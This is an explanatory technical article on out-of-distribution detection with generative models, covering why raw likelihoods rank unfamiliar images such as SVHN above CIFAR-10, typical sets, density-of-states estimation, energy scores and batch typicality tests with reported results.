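# Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Comparing Raw Model Probabilities: Typicality Tests and Density-of-States Estimation

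## Detecting unfamiliar inputs by their probability, and where this fails

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. Most models produce an output whatever the input. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs will label a photograph of an aeroplane as one or the other, sometimes with high confidence. A detector could hold that photograph back or pass it to a person. Some detectors use a generative model, which learns the distribution of its training data and can then score how probable a new input is. The simplest rule is to flag inputs with low scores, but on several common image datasets this fails badly because unfamiliar images score higher than familiar ones. Typicality tests and density-of-states estimators address this failure by flagging an input when its score, or another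 number computed from it, is rare among ordinary data, whether the number is high or low.

### The task

*The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) defines the problem as deciding whether a new observation comes from the distribution behind the training data or from some other distribution. With examples of both, the designer could train an ordinary classifier, but only samples from the training distribution are available during training, so the detector has to detect data that nobody has described in advance.

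"Some other distribution" can mean several things. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) separates semantic shift, where new inputs belong to classes absent from training, from covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but their appearance changes, as when scans arrive from a different hospital. It also distinguishes OOD detection from anomaly detection. A very odd-looking cat is an anomaly among cat photographs, but it comes from the same distribution as the rest, so an ideal OOD detector would not flag it. Most experiments avoid these distinctions by training on one whole dataset and testing whether the detector can tell it from another. "CIFAR-10 to SVHN" means that a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, is tested on whether it can tell them from the images in SVHN, which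 show house numbers from Google Street View.

### How a generative model scores an input

The score is usually the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability or density that the trained model assigns to an input. The way to compute it depends on the type of model.

A normalizing flow is an invertible function that turns an input x into a vector z of the same length. Training adjusts the function until the z vectors of the training data resemble Gaussian noise. The log-likelihood is then

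log q(x) = log q(z) + log|J|

where q(z) is the Gaussian density of the noise vector and J is the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives of z with respect to x. The term log|J| accounts for stretching. If a one-dimensional flow doubles all lengths on the way from x to z, the probability over an interval of noise belongs to an interval of x half as long, so the density of x is twice that of z. Glow, the flow that recurs most often in this field, consists largely of layers that copy half of the vector and scale and shift the other half by amounts computed from the copied part. This design makes both the inverse and J cheap to compute.

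An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, and the log-likelihood of an image is the sum of the log-probabilities of its pixels. A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes an input as a distribution over a short hidden vector, then decodes that vector to reconstruct the input. Computing its exact likelihood would require integrating over all possible hidden vectors, so practitioners use a lower bound instead. Kim and Yoon (2026) point out in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* that generative adversarial networks have no tractable likelihood, so this section does not discuss them further.

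For continuous data, the score is a density, which gives a probability only when integrated over a region. The density at a single point depends on how the data are represented. For example, if x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, its density is 1 throughout that range. If we record y = x² instead, the density becomes 1/(2√y), which is highest near 0 and lowest at 1. A rule that flags low density would now flag values near 1, even though the same objects are just as likely to occur as before.

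### Thresholds, false alarms and AUROC

The usual detector classifies an input as OOD if its log-likelihood falls below a chosen threshold. The designer can set the false-alarm rate using only in-distribution data. If 5% of held-out images from the training source fall below the threshold, about 5% of future images from that source will too. The miss rate, however, depends on OOD data that the designer does not have.

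To compare detectors without choosing one threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches against the share of in-distribution inputs that it wrongly flags, over all possible thresholds. The area equals the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher anomaly score than a random in-distribution one. Suppose three in-distribution images have anomaly scores of 1, 2 and 4, and three OOD images have scores of 3, 5 and 6. The OOD image has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 3 against 4), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5. If the two groups traded scores, the AUROC would drop to 1/9, or about 0.11, because the scores would separate the groups equally well but in the wrong order.

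### Bishop's rule

Christopher Bishop proposed a test of this kind in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). Industry was slow to adopt neural networks because it was hard to demonstrate that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, and Bishop saw novel inputs as an important potential source of error. He related the novelty of an input to the reliability of the network's output and tried the procedure on monitoring oil flow in multiphase pipelines. The reasoning behind a density threshold is that a network has few examples to learn from where the training data are sparse, so its outputs there deserve less trust.

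Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020) report in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the model learned from four classes and had to detect data from a fifth, with each input a vector of 16 features. They suspect that the success was a coincidence or was partly due to the low dimension. By comparison, a CIFAR-10 photograph, at 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, is a vector of 3,072 numbers.

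The rule has some theoretical support. For a given false alarm rate, the best test flags the inputs whose OOD density is largest relative to their in-distribution density. If OOD data are spread evenly over the whole input space, the OOD density is constant, so the test depends only on the in-distribution density. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that the likelihood is the optimal detector in this case.

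The argument fails when foreign data have a structure of their own. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which ordinary data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and foreign data follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. The true density of the ordinary data is equal at −2 and 2, so a detector that uses it treats both values as equally suspicious, although foreign values cluster around 2. Its AUROC works out to about 0.86, while flagging large values gives about 0.92. A model whose mean is far too low ranks values in this second way, so a worse model of the training data can be a better detector.

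### The finding of 2018

In practice, the problem was much worse than a loss of a few points of AUROC. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a version of Glow small enough for one graphics processor on CIFAR-10 and, separately, on FashionMNIST, a set of 28-by-28 greyscale pictures of clothing. They then computed the log-likelihood of held-out images from the training source and of same-sized images from another dataset, using SVHN for the CIFAR-10 model and the handwritten digits of MNIST for the FashionMNIST model. They reported bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

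| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Held-out images, same source | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Images from the other source | 2.389 (SVHN) | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| One constant image | 0.589 (grey) | 0.339 (black) |
| Random pixels | 15.773 | 8.686 |

The CIFAR-10 model encodes SVHN house numbers in 1.075 fewer bits per dimension than held-out CIFAR-10 photographs. Over 3,072 dimensions that comes to about 3,300 bits, so the density at an average SVHN image is higher by a factor of roughly 2 to the power 3,300. The whole histogram of SVHN log-likelihoods is shifted toward higher values, so outliers don't explain the gap. Flagging low-probability inputs would still catch random pixels, which are close to the evenly spread OOD data for which theory favours this rule. A Glow model trained on SVHN gives SVHN test images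 2.057 bits per dimension, only a third of a bit better than the CIFAR-10 model does, so house numbers seem to be easy to predict whether or not the model was trained on them.

The pattern extended to other datasets and models. Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, also assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CelebA images. Glow trained on ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection, assigned much higher likelihoods to SVHN than to ImageNet images, and modestly higher ones to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. PixelCNN and a VAE showed the same reversal on both of the original pairs. But the reversal disappears when the training and test datasets are swapped. Glow trained on SVHN assigns lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images, consistent with Bishop's rule, and a model trained on digits does the same for clothing.

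Nalisnick and colleagues tried several ways to fix or explain the failure. Averaging the likelihoods of five independently trained Glows left the gap almost unchanged. Stopping the training early would not have helped, because the likelihood curves for SVHN and CIFAR-10 never crossed. They also split the flow formula into its two terms. The Gaussian term, log q(z), was slightly lower for SVHN, as it should be, but the stretching term, log|J|, was so much higher that it more than offset this. The stretching term can't fully explain the failure, though, because SVHN still scored higher in a variant of Glow where J is the same for all inputs. Their explanation is based on the smaller variance of SVHN's pixel values, and greying the images, which shrinks the variance, did raise their likelihood. Later authors dispute the underlying cause.

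Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) observe in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that samples from the CIFAR-10 model never look like house numbers, even though the model gives house numbers high density. The all-black image had the highest density of any input they had tried on the FashionMNIST model, yet nobody had seen the model generate one. This is possible because a point with very high density can lie in a region so small that samples almost never land there.

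### Newer models

The problem persists in image generators developed since 2018. Bomatter and colleagues trained flows by flow matching, a recent method in which a network learns the velocities that carry noise towards data, and used the plain log-likelihood as the detector. The AUROC was 0.105 with CIFAR-10 as the training set and SVHN as the foreign data, and 0.179 for CelebA to SVHN. Swapping CIFAR-10 and SVHN raised it to 0.980, the same asymmetry seen in older models. For CIFAR-10 to CelebA it was 0.496, about chance. Kim and Yoon also found the reversal in Glow, with SVHN as the foreign data and either CIFAR-10 or CelebA as the training set.

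Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, also have this problem. Li and colleagues report that a Diffusion Transformer can fail catastrophically when its diffusion loss serves as the score. That loss is not an exact likelihood, so the result is only loosely comparable to those for flows. But some diffusion models do provide exact likelihoods, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) attributes the same limitations to them. A closer fit to the training data does not reliably help either. Li and colleagues trained several sizes of RealNVP, a forerunner of Glow, on CelebA, and the versions that gave faces higher likelihoods were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

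The one-sided rule can still work outside these image pairs. *FlowGuard* (2026) describes a defence for the intrusion-detection systems of energy networks, which an attacker may try to copy by sending them synthetic queries. A flow-matching model computes the likelihood of each query, and the defence flags those that fall below the range accepted for legitimate queries. The paper cites the CIFAR-10 and SVHN result and warns that the direction of the test needs calibrating for the data and model. That is possible when one knows roughly what the foreign data will look like, as with a particular kind of attack, but in the general OOD task one does not have this knowledge.

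### From "low" to "unusual"

Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would help with some dataset pairs and fail on others. CIFAR-10 to SVHN would improve from 0.105 to 0.895, but SVHN to CIFAR-10 would fall from 0.980 to 0.020. The designer cannot tell from the training data whether a future unfamiliar source will get unusually high or unusually low likelihoods. The training data do show how often ordinary inputs get each log-likelihood, so a detector can flag any value that is rare among them, whether high or low. Nalisnick and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had treated abnormally high density as a warning sign.

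Morningstar and colleagues call the quantity of interest the "probability of the model probability". Bishop's rule flags an input if its probability is low, whereas the newer detectors test whether that probability is usual for data from the training source. The same test can be applied equally well to any other number computed from the input.

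## Typical sets and the density of states

A detector can treat a very high log-likelihood as suspicious only if ordinary data rarely reach it. This is often true in high dimensions, even for a model that fits its data perfectly. In information theory, the typical set describes where samples land. Statistical physics has a parallel idea, the density of states.

### A string too probable to occur

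The effect is easiest to see when the outcomes can be counted. In *The Source Coding Theorem*, a chapter of his information theory textbook, MacKay (2003) considers strings of 100 binary symbols, each independently 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The probability of a string depends only on how many 1s it contains.

| Number of 1s | log2 probability of one such string | Number of such strings | Total probability |
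|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −15.2 | 1 | 0.00003 |
| 5 | −31.1 | 75 million | 0.034 |
| 10 | −46.9 | 17 trillion | 0.132 |
| 20 | −78.6 | 5 × 10^20 | 0.001 |
| 100 | −332 | 1 | 10^−100 |

The all-zero string is the most probable string, but it turns up about once in 38,000 draws. Any particular string with ten 1s is 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are 17 trillion such strings, so together they make up 13% of all draws. MacKay prints fifteen random samples with log2 probabilities from −65.9 to −37.3, all far below the all-zero string's −15.2. A detector that flagged improbable strings would therefore pass the all-zero string more readily than any of the fifteen samples.

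### Entropy and the typical set

The entropy H of a distribution is the average of −log p(x) over data from the distribution itself. For discrete data that is

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

and for continuous data an integral replaces the sum. One symbol in the example has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so a string of 100 has 46.9 bits, and the fifteen samples scatter around the corresponding log probability. The continuous version is less well behaved. It can be negative, and it depends on the units of measurement: halving all lengths in d dimensions lowers it by d log 2.

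Nalisnick and colleagues take their definition of the typical set from the standard textbook by Thomas Cover and Joy Thomas. For independent draws, it contains every sequence of N inputs that satisfies

H − ε ≤ −(1/N) Σ log p(x_n) ≤ H + ε

where ε is a small positive number. The middle expression is an average of N independent terms, each with mean H, so by the law of large numbers it converges to H as N grows. This result is the asymptotic equipartition property. Chebyshev's inequality gives a rough idea of the speed: if a single term has variance σ², the average misses H by ε or more with probability at most σ²/(Nε²). For large enough N, a random sequence therefore falls in the typical set with probability above 1 − ε.

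The typical set is also small compared with the set of all possible strings. With logarithms to base 2, each member has a probability of at least 2^(−N(H+ε)). These probabilities cannot sum to more than 1, so the set has at most 2^(N(H+ε)) members. For strings of 100 symbols, MacKay sets the tolerance at 0.29 bits per symbol, which admits strings with between one and nineteen 1s. These strings hold 99.8% of the probability but make up only about one in seven billion of all possible strings. The all-zero string is excluded because its log2 probability is 31.7 bits above the average, and the tolerance over the whole string is 29 bits. For strings of 1,000 symbols, he lowers the tolerance to 0.09 bits per symbol, which narrows the permitted share of 1s from 1–19% to 7.2–12.8%. The set still holds about the same share of the probability.

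Members of a typical set can differ greatly in probability, and MacKay warns against taking "equipartition" to mean that they are equally probable. In the 100-symbol set, a string with a single 1 is about 10^17 times as probable as a string with nineteen. The disparity grows with string length N. If the coverage is held constant, ε can shrink only as 1/√N, so the permitted range of log probabilities, 2Nε, grows as √N. The probabilities are alike only in that their logarithms differ by little relative to N.

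The typical set is also not the smallest set with high probability. To build the smallest one, you start with the all-zero string and add strings in descending order of probability until their total probability is high enough. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the two sets have sizes of the same order. The typical set therefore excludes the most probable string partly because of how it is defined, and critics of typicality have called that choice arbitrary.

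The theorem concerns long sequences of draws, whereas a detector often has to judge one image. Nalisnick and colleagues handle this by treating the dimensions of a single input as the sequence. If the density factorizes over the dimensions, log p(x) is a sum of d independent terms, and a large d can take the place of a large N. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly dependent, so the theorem does not guarantee that log-likelihoods of real images cluster around the entropy.

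### The Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions

A case where the factorization holds exactly is the standard Gaussian, in which every coordinate is independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Take d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR image. If r is the distance of x from the centre, then

−log p(x) = r²/2 + (d/2) log 2π

With natural logarithms, −log p at the centre, where the density peaks, is (d/2) log 2π, or about 2,823. For a random draw, each squared coordinate averages 1, so r²/2 averages d/2, or 1,536, and −log p averages about 4,359, which is the entropy. The variance of r²/2 is also d/2, so its standard deviation is about 39. The value of −log p at the centre is therefore about 39 standard deviations below the average, and a rule that flags only low-likelihood inputs would not flag it.

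The distance in standard deviations grows with the dimension d as √(d/2). It is 1 for d = 2 and about 2.8 for d = 16, the number of features in Bishop's pipeline data. A one-sided rule loses little in two dimensions, where points near the centre are fairly common.

The typical set of this Gaussian is a thin shell. For a single draw, the condition in the definition reduces to |r² − d|/2 ≤ ε. With ε at two standard deviations, about 78, the condition holds for radii from 54.0 to 56.8, which contain roughly 95% of draws. The general result is the Gaussian annulus theorem. The course notes *Gaussian Annulus Theorem* state that, for any β up to √d, all but at most 3e^(−cβ²) of the probability lies at radii between √d − β and √d + β, where c is a fixed positive constant. This bound does not depend on d, so the shell moves outward as the dimension rises but gets no thicker.

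The growth of volume with radius explains where the shell lies. The volume of a thin layer at radius r is proportional to r^(d−1), so in 3,072 dimensions, shrinking a ball's radius by 1% leaves only about 4 parts in 10^14 of its volume. Moving from half the typical radius to the typical radius multiplies the density by e^(−1,152) and the volume of a layer by about e^(2,129), so the probability in the layer increases by a factor of about e^(977). Beyond √d, density falls faster than volume grows, and the probability per layer declines.

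Nalisnick and colleagues illustrate the same fact with a Gaussian whose mean is an all-grey image. That image has the highest density, but samples never resemble it because they carry the noise that puts them on the shell. They conjecture that the same mismatch between high density and typical samples explains why house numbers outscore CIFAR-10 photographs. They also note that Hyunsun Choi and colleagues, who had studied the failure independently, considered typicality as an explanation and decided it was not a crucial factor.

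The Gaussian is only an analogy here. Whatever a Gaussian's variances, −log p at its peak is d/2 below its average, or 0.72 bits per dimension. In the CIFAR-10 Glow, the gap between house numbers and photographs is 1.075 bits per dimension, more than a Gaussian allows even at its peak. The house numbers also did not sit near the centre of Glow's noise space, because their slightly lower Gaussian term puts them somewhat further out than the photographs. The general principle that a high density does not make a value common still applies.

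### Energy and the density of states

The same competition between probability and volume determines what energy a physical system is likely to have. A system at temperature T occupies a configuration x with probability proportional to the Boltzmann weight e^(−E(x)/T), where E(x) is the configuration's energy and Boltzmann's constant is set to 1. Low-energy configurations are individually the most probable, but there may be very few of them.

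Any probability density fits this form. Define the energy of an input as

E(x) = −log p(x)

and set T = 1. The Boltzmann weight e^(−E(x)) is then simply p(x). High likelihood means low energy, and the entropy is the average energy. The density of states, g(E), measures how much of the space has a given energy:

g(E) = ∫ δ(E(x) − E) dx

The delta function δ keeps only the inputs whose energy equals E. Put another way, g(E) multiplied by a small width dE is the volume of the region with energies between E and E + dE. Every input in that region has nearly the same density, e^(−E), so the probability of observing an energy in the interval is volume times density:

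P(E) = g(E) e^(−E)

The table of binary strings shows the discrete version. Its second column gives the logarithm of the weight, its third gives the number of states, and its fourth gives the number of states multiplied by the weight. Gas molecules follow the same rule. Their most probable velocity is zero, but hardly any are at rest because many more velocities correspond to moderate speeds.

For the standard Gaussian all of these quantities have exact formulas. Let u = E − (d/2) log 2π, the energy above its minimum, so that u = r²/2. A sphere of radius r in d dimensions has surface area 2π^(d/2) r^(d−1)/Γ(d/2), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The layer between r and r + dr has this area times dr as its volume. To express that volume in terms of energy, substitute r = √(2u) and dr = du/√(2u). The result is

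g(E) = (2π)^(d/2) u^(d/2−1) / Γ(d/2)

The Boltzmann weight is e^(−E) = (2π)^(−d/2) e^(−u). In the product the powers of 2π cancel, leaving

P(E) = u^(d/2−1) e^(−u) / Γ(d/2)

This is the Gamma(d/2, 1) distribution, whose mean and variance are both d/2, in agreement with the figures above. Morningstar and colleagues work through the same example in an appendix. They give both terms of the energy the wrong sign, but their formula for the final distribution is correct.

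Near the mean energy, changes in g and the weight nearly cancel. Going from the mean to one standard deviation above it multiplies g by about e^38.7 and the weight by about e^(−39.2), so P falls only to about 0.6 of its value at the mean. At the centre, u and g are both zero, so energies near zero are rare however large the weight is.

### What a detector estimates

Morningstar and colleagues named their density-of-states estimator (DoSE) after g, and their main text gives the textbook integral for g. However, a density fitted to samples estimates P. If we compute the energy of many draws from p and make a histogram, the share of draws in each bin approaches the total probability of the inputs in that bin, which already includes the weight e^(−E). To recover g, we would have to draw inputs uniformly from the whole space or weight each sample by e^(E) to cancel the e^(−E). In their Gaussian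 appendix, they also call the final distribution the "density of states", although it is P.

P is the useful quantity for a detector because it is small at both ends of the energy range. The Gaussian's g rises with energy without limit, so a rule that flagged small values of g would catch inputs near the centre but accept every high-energy input, including random noise. Raising the temperature shifts P to higher energies because the samples spread out, but it doesn't change g, which depends only on the energy function.

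The formula P(E) = g(E)e^(−E) relies on the statistic being the energy itself, so that all inputs with the same value share the same density. For any other statistic T(x), inputs with equal values can have different densities, and the general expression is

P(T) = ∫ p(x) δ(T(x) − T) dx

A histogram estimates this just as well. Whether a point looks unusual depends on the statistic. Morningstar and colleagues drew 100,000 samples from a 100-dimensional standard Gaussian and compared the centre with them. The centre's norm and log-likelihood are far outside the range of the samples, but its first coordinate is 0, the most common value. Its largest coordinate is also 0, which is extremely unusual, because all 100 coordinates of a random draw are 0 or less with probability only 2^(−100).

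In practice the samples are training images, whose distribution doesn't exactly match the model's. If q is the model's density and the detector uses the energy E = −log q(x) as its score, a histogram of E over training images shows how often real images get each score. The histogram equals g(E)e^(−E) only if the model is perfect. Because the histogram comes from real images, the detector can learn which scores are normal even if the model fits badly.

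The full distribution P(E) also holds more information than the entropy. Consider a source that draws half its data from the standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and the other half from one with twice the standard deviation. Energies from the first half cluster around 4,360 and those from the second around 6,489, each with a spread of about 39. The entropy is about 5,424, which is 27 standard deviations from both clusters. P(E) is practically zero there, but a test that scores single inputs by their distance from the entropy would rate energies there as the most normal. The equipartition property still holds for this source, but only for averages over many draws. The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues measures distance from the entropy, whereas DoSE fits the distribution, so the two can disagree about such data.

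### The energy score for classifiers

A different detector also borrows from statistical physics, and its vocabulary invites confusion with this one. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, compute an energy from an ordinary classifier. Such a network gives each of its K classes a number, the logit f_i(x), and a function called the softmax turns the logits into class probabilities. Liu and colleagues treat −f_y(x) as the energy of input x together with label y, then combine the labels into a Helmholtz free energy:

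E(x) = −T log Σ e^(f_i(x)/T)

Their detector classifies an input as OOD if this energy is above a threshold. The sum inside the logarithm runs over the K labels of one input, whereas the density of states counts inputs.

The free energy uses information that the softmax discards. In a two-class network, the logits (10, 0) and (3, −7) give identical class probabilities because the softmax depends only on the difference between logits, but at T = 1 the energies are about −10 and −3. Liu and colleagues give a real example with a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number. The classifier gave them top class probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

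If e^(−E(x)/T) has a finite integral Z over all inputs, dividing by Z turns it into a density with log p(x) = −E(x)/T − log Z. Z is the same for every input, so thresholding the energy is equivalent to thresholding this log density. Liu and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer the energy score to softmax confidence, and they argue that training lowers the energy of the training data. But the usual classification loss does not determine the energy, because adding the same amount to all logits of an input changes its energy without changing its class probabilities or the loss. How closely the energy follows the density of real data therefore has to be tested empirically.

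The energy score's results on CIFAR-10 were good but uneven. Liu and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 test images, then measured the share of images from six other datasets that it wrongly accepted. The average fell from 51.0% with softmax confidence to 33.0% with the energy score. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and for SVHN it dropped from 0.919 to 0.910. Both SVHN figures are still far above those of flow likelihoods on the same pair of datasets, but the classifier was trained with class labels, which the flows did not use.

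The rule is still one-sided. An input with far lower energy than any training example would pass as ordinary, just as an all-grey image passes Bishop's test. Using energies instead of likelihoods does not by itself improve detection either. The master's thesis *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (Elflein, 2021) reports that energy-based models that learned the density of the training data did not inherently outperform other density estimators on most datasets.

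## Testing whether the log-likelihood is typical

In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues based a test for OOD data on the definition of the typical set. The test averages −log q(x) over a batch of M inputs and rejects the batch if that average is too far above or below the model's entropy. It works with any model whose likelihood one can compute or closely approximate, including flows, autoregressive models and VAEs. Most classical tests of whether data fit a distribution instead need its cumulative distribution function, which nobody can compute for a neural network that models thousands of pixels.

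### The procedure

Most of the computation takes place before any new data arrive:

1. Average −log q(x) over the training set. The result, Ĥ, serves as the estimate of the entropy.
2. Draw K batches of M inputs, with replacement, from validation data that the model did not train on. For each batch compute the gap between its average −log q(x) and Ĥ, ignoring the sign.
3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the K gaps.
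4. In use, compute the same gap for each new batch and reject the batch if the gap exceeds the threshold.

The resampling in step 2, called the bootstrap, avoids the need for K separate datasets to measure how much the averages of ordinary batches vary. The validation data can't include images the model was trained on, because models tend to give those images higher likelihoods than other images from the same source.

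Nalisnick and colleagues used K = 50 and saw no marked change with larger values. The 99th percentile of 50 gaps lies between the two largest. The gap for a new ordinary batch will exceed the largest about 2% of the time and the second largest about 4% of the time, so the real false-alarm rate should be a little above the nominal 1%. They measured rates from 0 to 5%.

The threshold also includes a bias because Ĥ is computed from training data. In the 2018 Glow model, held-out CIFAR-10 images took 0.078 more bits per dimension to encode than training images, or about 240 bits per image. As batches grow, the gap for in-distribution batches settles near this offset instead of near zero. An out-of-distribution source will pass at any batch size if its average negative log-likelihood differs from Ĥ by less than the offset. Computing Ĥ from validation data would remove the offset.

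### Two estimates of the entropy

A model's entropy can be estimated by averaging −log q(x) over images generated from the model or over its training images. Nalisnick and colleagues compared the two and found that the training average, known as the resubstitution estimator, was clearly better. They trained Glow on FashionMNIST and tested it on NotMNIST, a set of letters in assorted typefaces. The test rejected all of the NotMNIST batches of 25 when the estimate came from training images, and none when it came from generated images. For Glow trained on ImageNet, the test rejected 78% of pairs of house numbers with training images and 29% with generated images. Generated images gave the better result in only one setting, where the model was trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST in batches of two. They attribute the generally worse results with generated images to the wider spread of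 likelihoods among those images, and suspect that better generative models would help.

The two estimators converge to different quantities. If p is the true distribution of the data, the training average converges to

−E_p[log q(x)] = H(p) + KL(p, q)

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p, q) is zero if the model is perfect and positive otherwise. This is the cross-entropy of p and q, and adding training images does not bring it any closer to the entropy of q. The version of the test that works best therefore measures whether new inputs score like the training data. It no longer measures whether they belong to the typical set of the model.

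This departure from the theory has a benefit. Morningstar and colleagues derive a bound for the case where one measures the gap from the true entropy H(p). An ordinary batch of size M then has a gap above ε with probability at most

(KL(p, q)² + Var[log q(x)]/M) / ε²

Larger batches reduce the variance term but not the model's error. Measuring the gap from the cross-entropy instead removes the KL term, because the expected negative log-likelihood of in-distribution data is the cross-entropy by definition.

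A typicality test can raise many false alarms when its reference values come from the model's own samples. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used samples from probabilistic circuits, which are networks of sums and products that compute exact probabilities efficiently, because they assumed no held-out data was available. They treated one class of each dataset as ordinary and each remaining class as foreign, and set the target false-alarm rate at 5%. The test kept to that rate at every batch size when the circuit generated the batches. On real held-out data from five tabular datasets, false alarms rose from 4.8% at size 10 to 42% at size 500 and 75% at size 1,000. At size 1,000, the test rejected ordinary batches almost as often as foreign ones, of which it caught 85%. A threshold from real validation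 data, as in the 2019 procedure, should prevent most of these false alarms.

Bhumika K and colleagues instead replace the single likelihood with a vector of likelihoods from many parts of the circuit, each covering some of the variables, and compute the expected vector exactly. On the tabular data, this test detected every foreign batch of 200 or more samples, but its false-alarm rate was 18% at batch size 1,000. On full-size MNIST digits, which the circuit modelled less accurately, the false-alarm rate at that size was 82%.

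### Why batches help

Averaging −log q(x) over a batch reduces noise but leaves a shift in the mean unchanged. Suppose that −log q(x) has a standard deviation of 39 among ordinary inputs, as in the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, and that a foreign source raises its mean by 20. For a single input, the shift is 0.5 standard deviations. The mean of 25 inputs has a standard deviation of 39/√25 = 7.8, so the same shift is 2.6 standard deviations. If the threshold allows 1% false alarms and the averages are roughly normal, the test detects about 2% of single foreign inputs, half of the batches of 25 and 99% of the batches of 100.

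The gain depends on the whole batch coming from one source. If only five of the 25 inputs are foreign, the mean shifts by 4, which is again 0.5 standard deviations, so the batch is no easier to detect than a single foreign input. Foreign inputs with unusually high likelihoods can also cancel out those with unusually low ones in the mean. Assuming a single source may suit a day's scans from one hospital machine, but it fails in a common case that Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) describe in *WAIC, but Why?*, where a model serves anonymous users over the internet. Each user may send only one request, and each user's data may come from a different source.

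### Results on images

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, PixelCNN and a VAE on FashionMNIST, and Glow on three sets of colour images. They used 5,000 images from each dataset's test split to set the thresholds and divided another 5,000 into batches for evaluation. They repeated this ten times with new random splits. The table shows what share of the batches from other datasets the test rejected.

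| Model and training set | Foreign images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 37% | 94% | 96% |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 99% | 100% | 100% |
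| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, SVHN | ImageNet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

When the model is trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, the best-known case where plain likelihoods fail, the test flags 42% of two-image SVHN batches and all ten-image batches, with a false alarm rate of about 1%. Detection is easiest for Glow trained on SVHN and hardest for Glow trained on ImageNet, which is much more varied. One theoretical explanation is that a model with higher entropy can have a larger typical set, which leaves more room for out-of-distribution data to fall inside it.

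The experiments also included five other tests. A t-test compares the mean log-likelihood of the batch with that of the training images, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the full distributions of log-likelihood. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and kernelized Stein discrepancy (KSD) measure the similarity of two images by the inner product of their log-likelihood gradients with respect to the pixels. MMD uses this similarity to compare the batch with training images, and KSD uses it to compare the batch with the model. The annulus test measures distances in the noise space of a flow. The next table gives rejection rates for batches of ten. MMD and KSD were too slow for the colour images.

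| Test | FashionMNIST to MNIST (Glow) | FashionMNIST to NotMNIST (Glow) | FashionMNIST to NotMNIST (PixelCNN) | CIFAR-10 to SVHN (Glow) | ImageNet to CIFAR-10 (Glow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality | 100% | 69% | 1% | 100% | 20% |
| t-test | 100% | 67% | 0% | 100% | 18% |
| KS | 100% | 61% | 0% | 100% | 29% |
| MMD | 63% | 37% | 100% | – | – |
| KSD | 21% | 1% | 61% | – | – |
| Annulus | 0% | 100% | – | 19% | 15% |

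The t-test almost matches the typicality test, and is slightly ahead for pairs of house numbers under the CIFAR-10 model, at 44% against 42%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from comparing average log-likelihoods in both directions, and little from the bootstrap. The typicality test leads most clearly on pairs of MNIST digits, where it flags 56% against the t-test's 23% with PixelCNN, and 37% against 20% with the VAE, but its false-alarm rate there was also higher, at 3% against 1%.

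The KS test rejected no batches of two in any experiment, since two values give very little evidence about the shape of a distribution. With larger batches, it can detect differences in spread that don't show up in the mean. It rejected 89% of CIFAR-10 batches of 25 under the ImageNet model, compared with 74% for the typicality test.

### The annulus test

Choi and colleagues devised the annulus test as a baseline for their own method. It scores an input by the distance of its noise vector z from the Gaussian shell of radius √d:

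| ‖z‖ − √d |

where ‖z‖ is the length of z. This is close to a typicality test on the Gaussian term of the likelihood alone, because −log q(z) depends only on ‖z‖. Here the exact entropy is available, so nobody has to estimate it.

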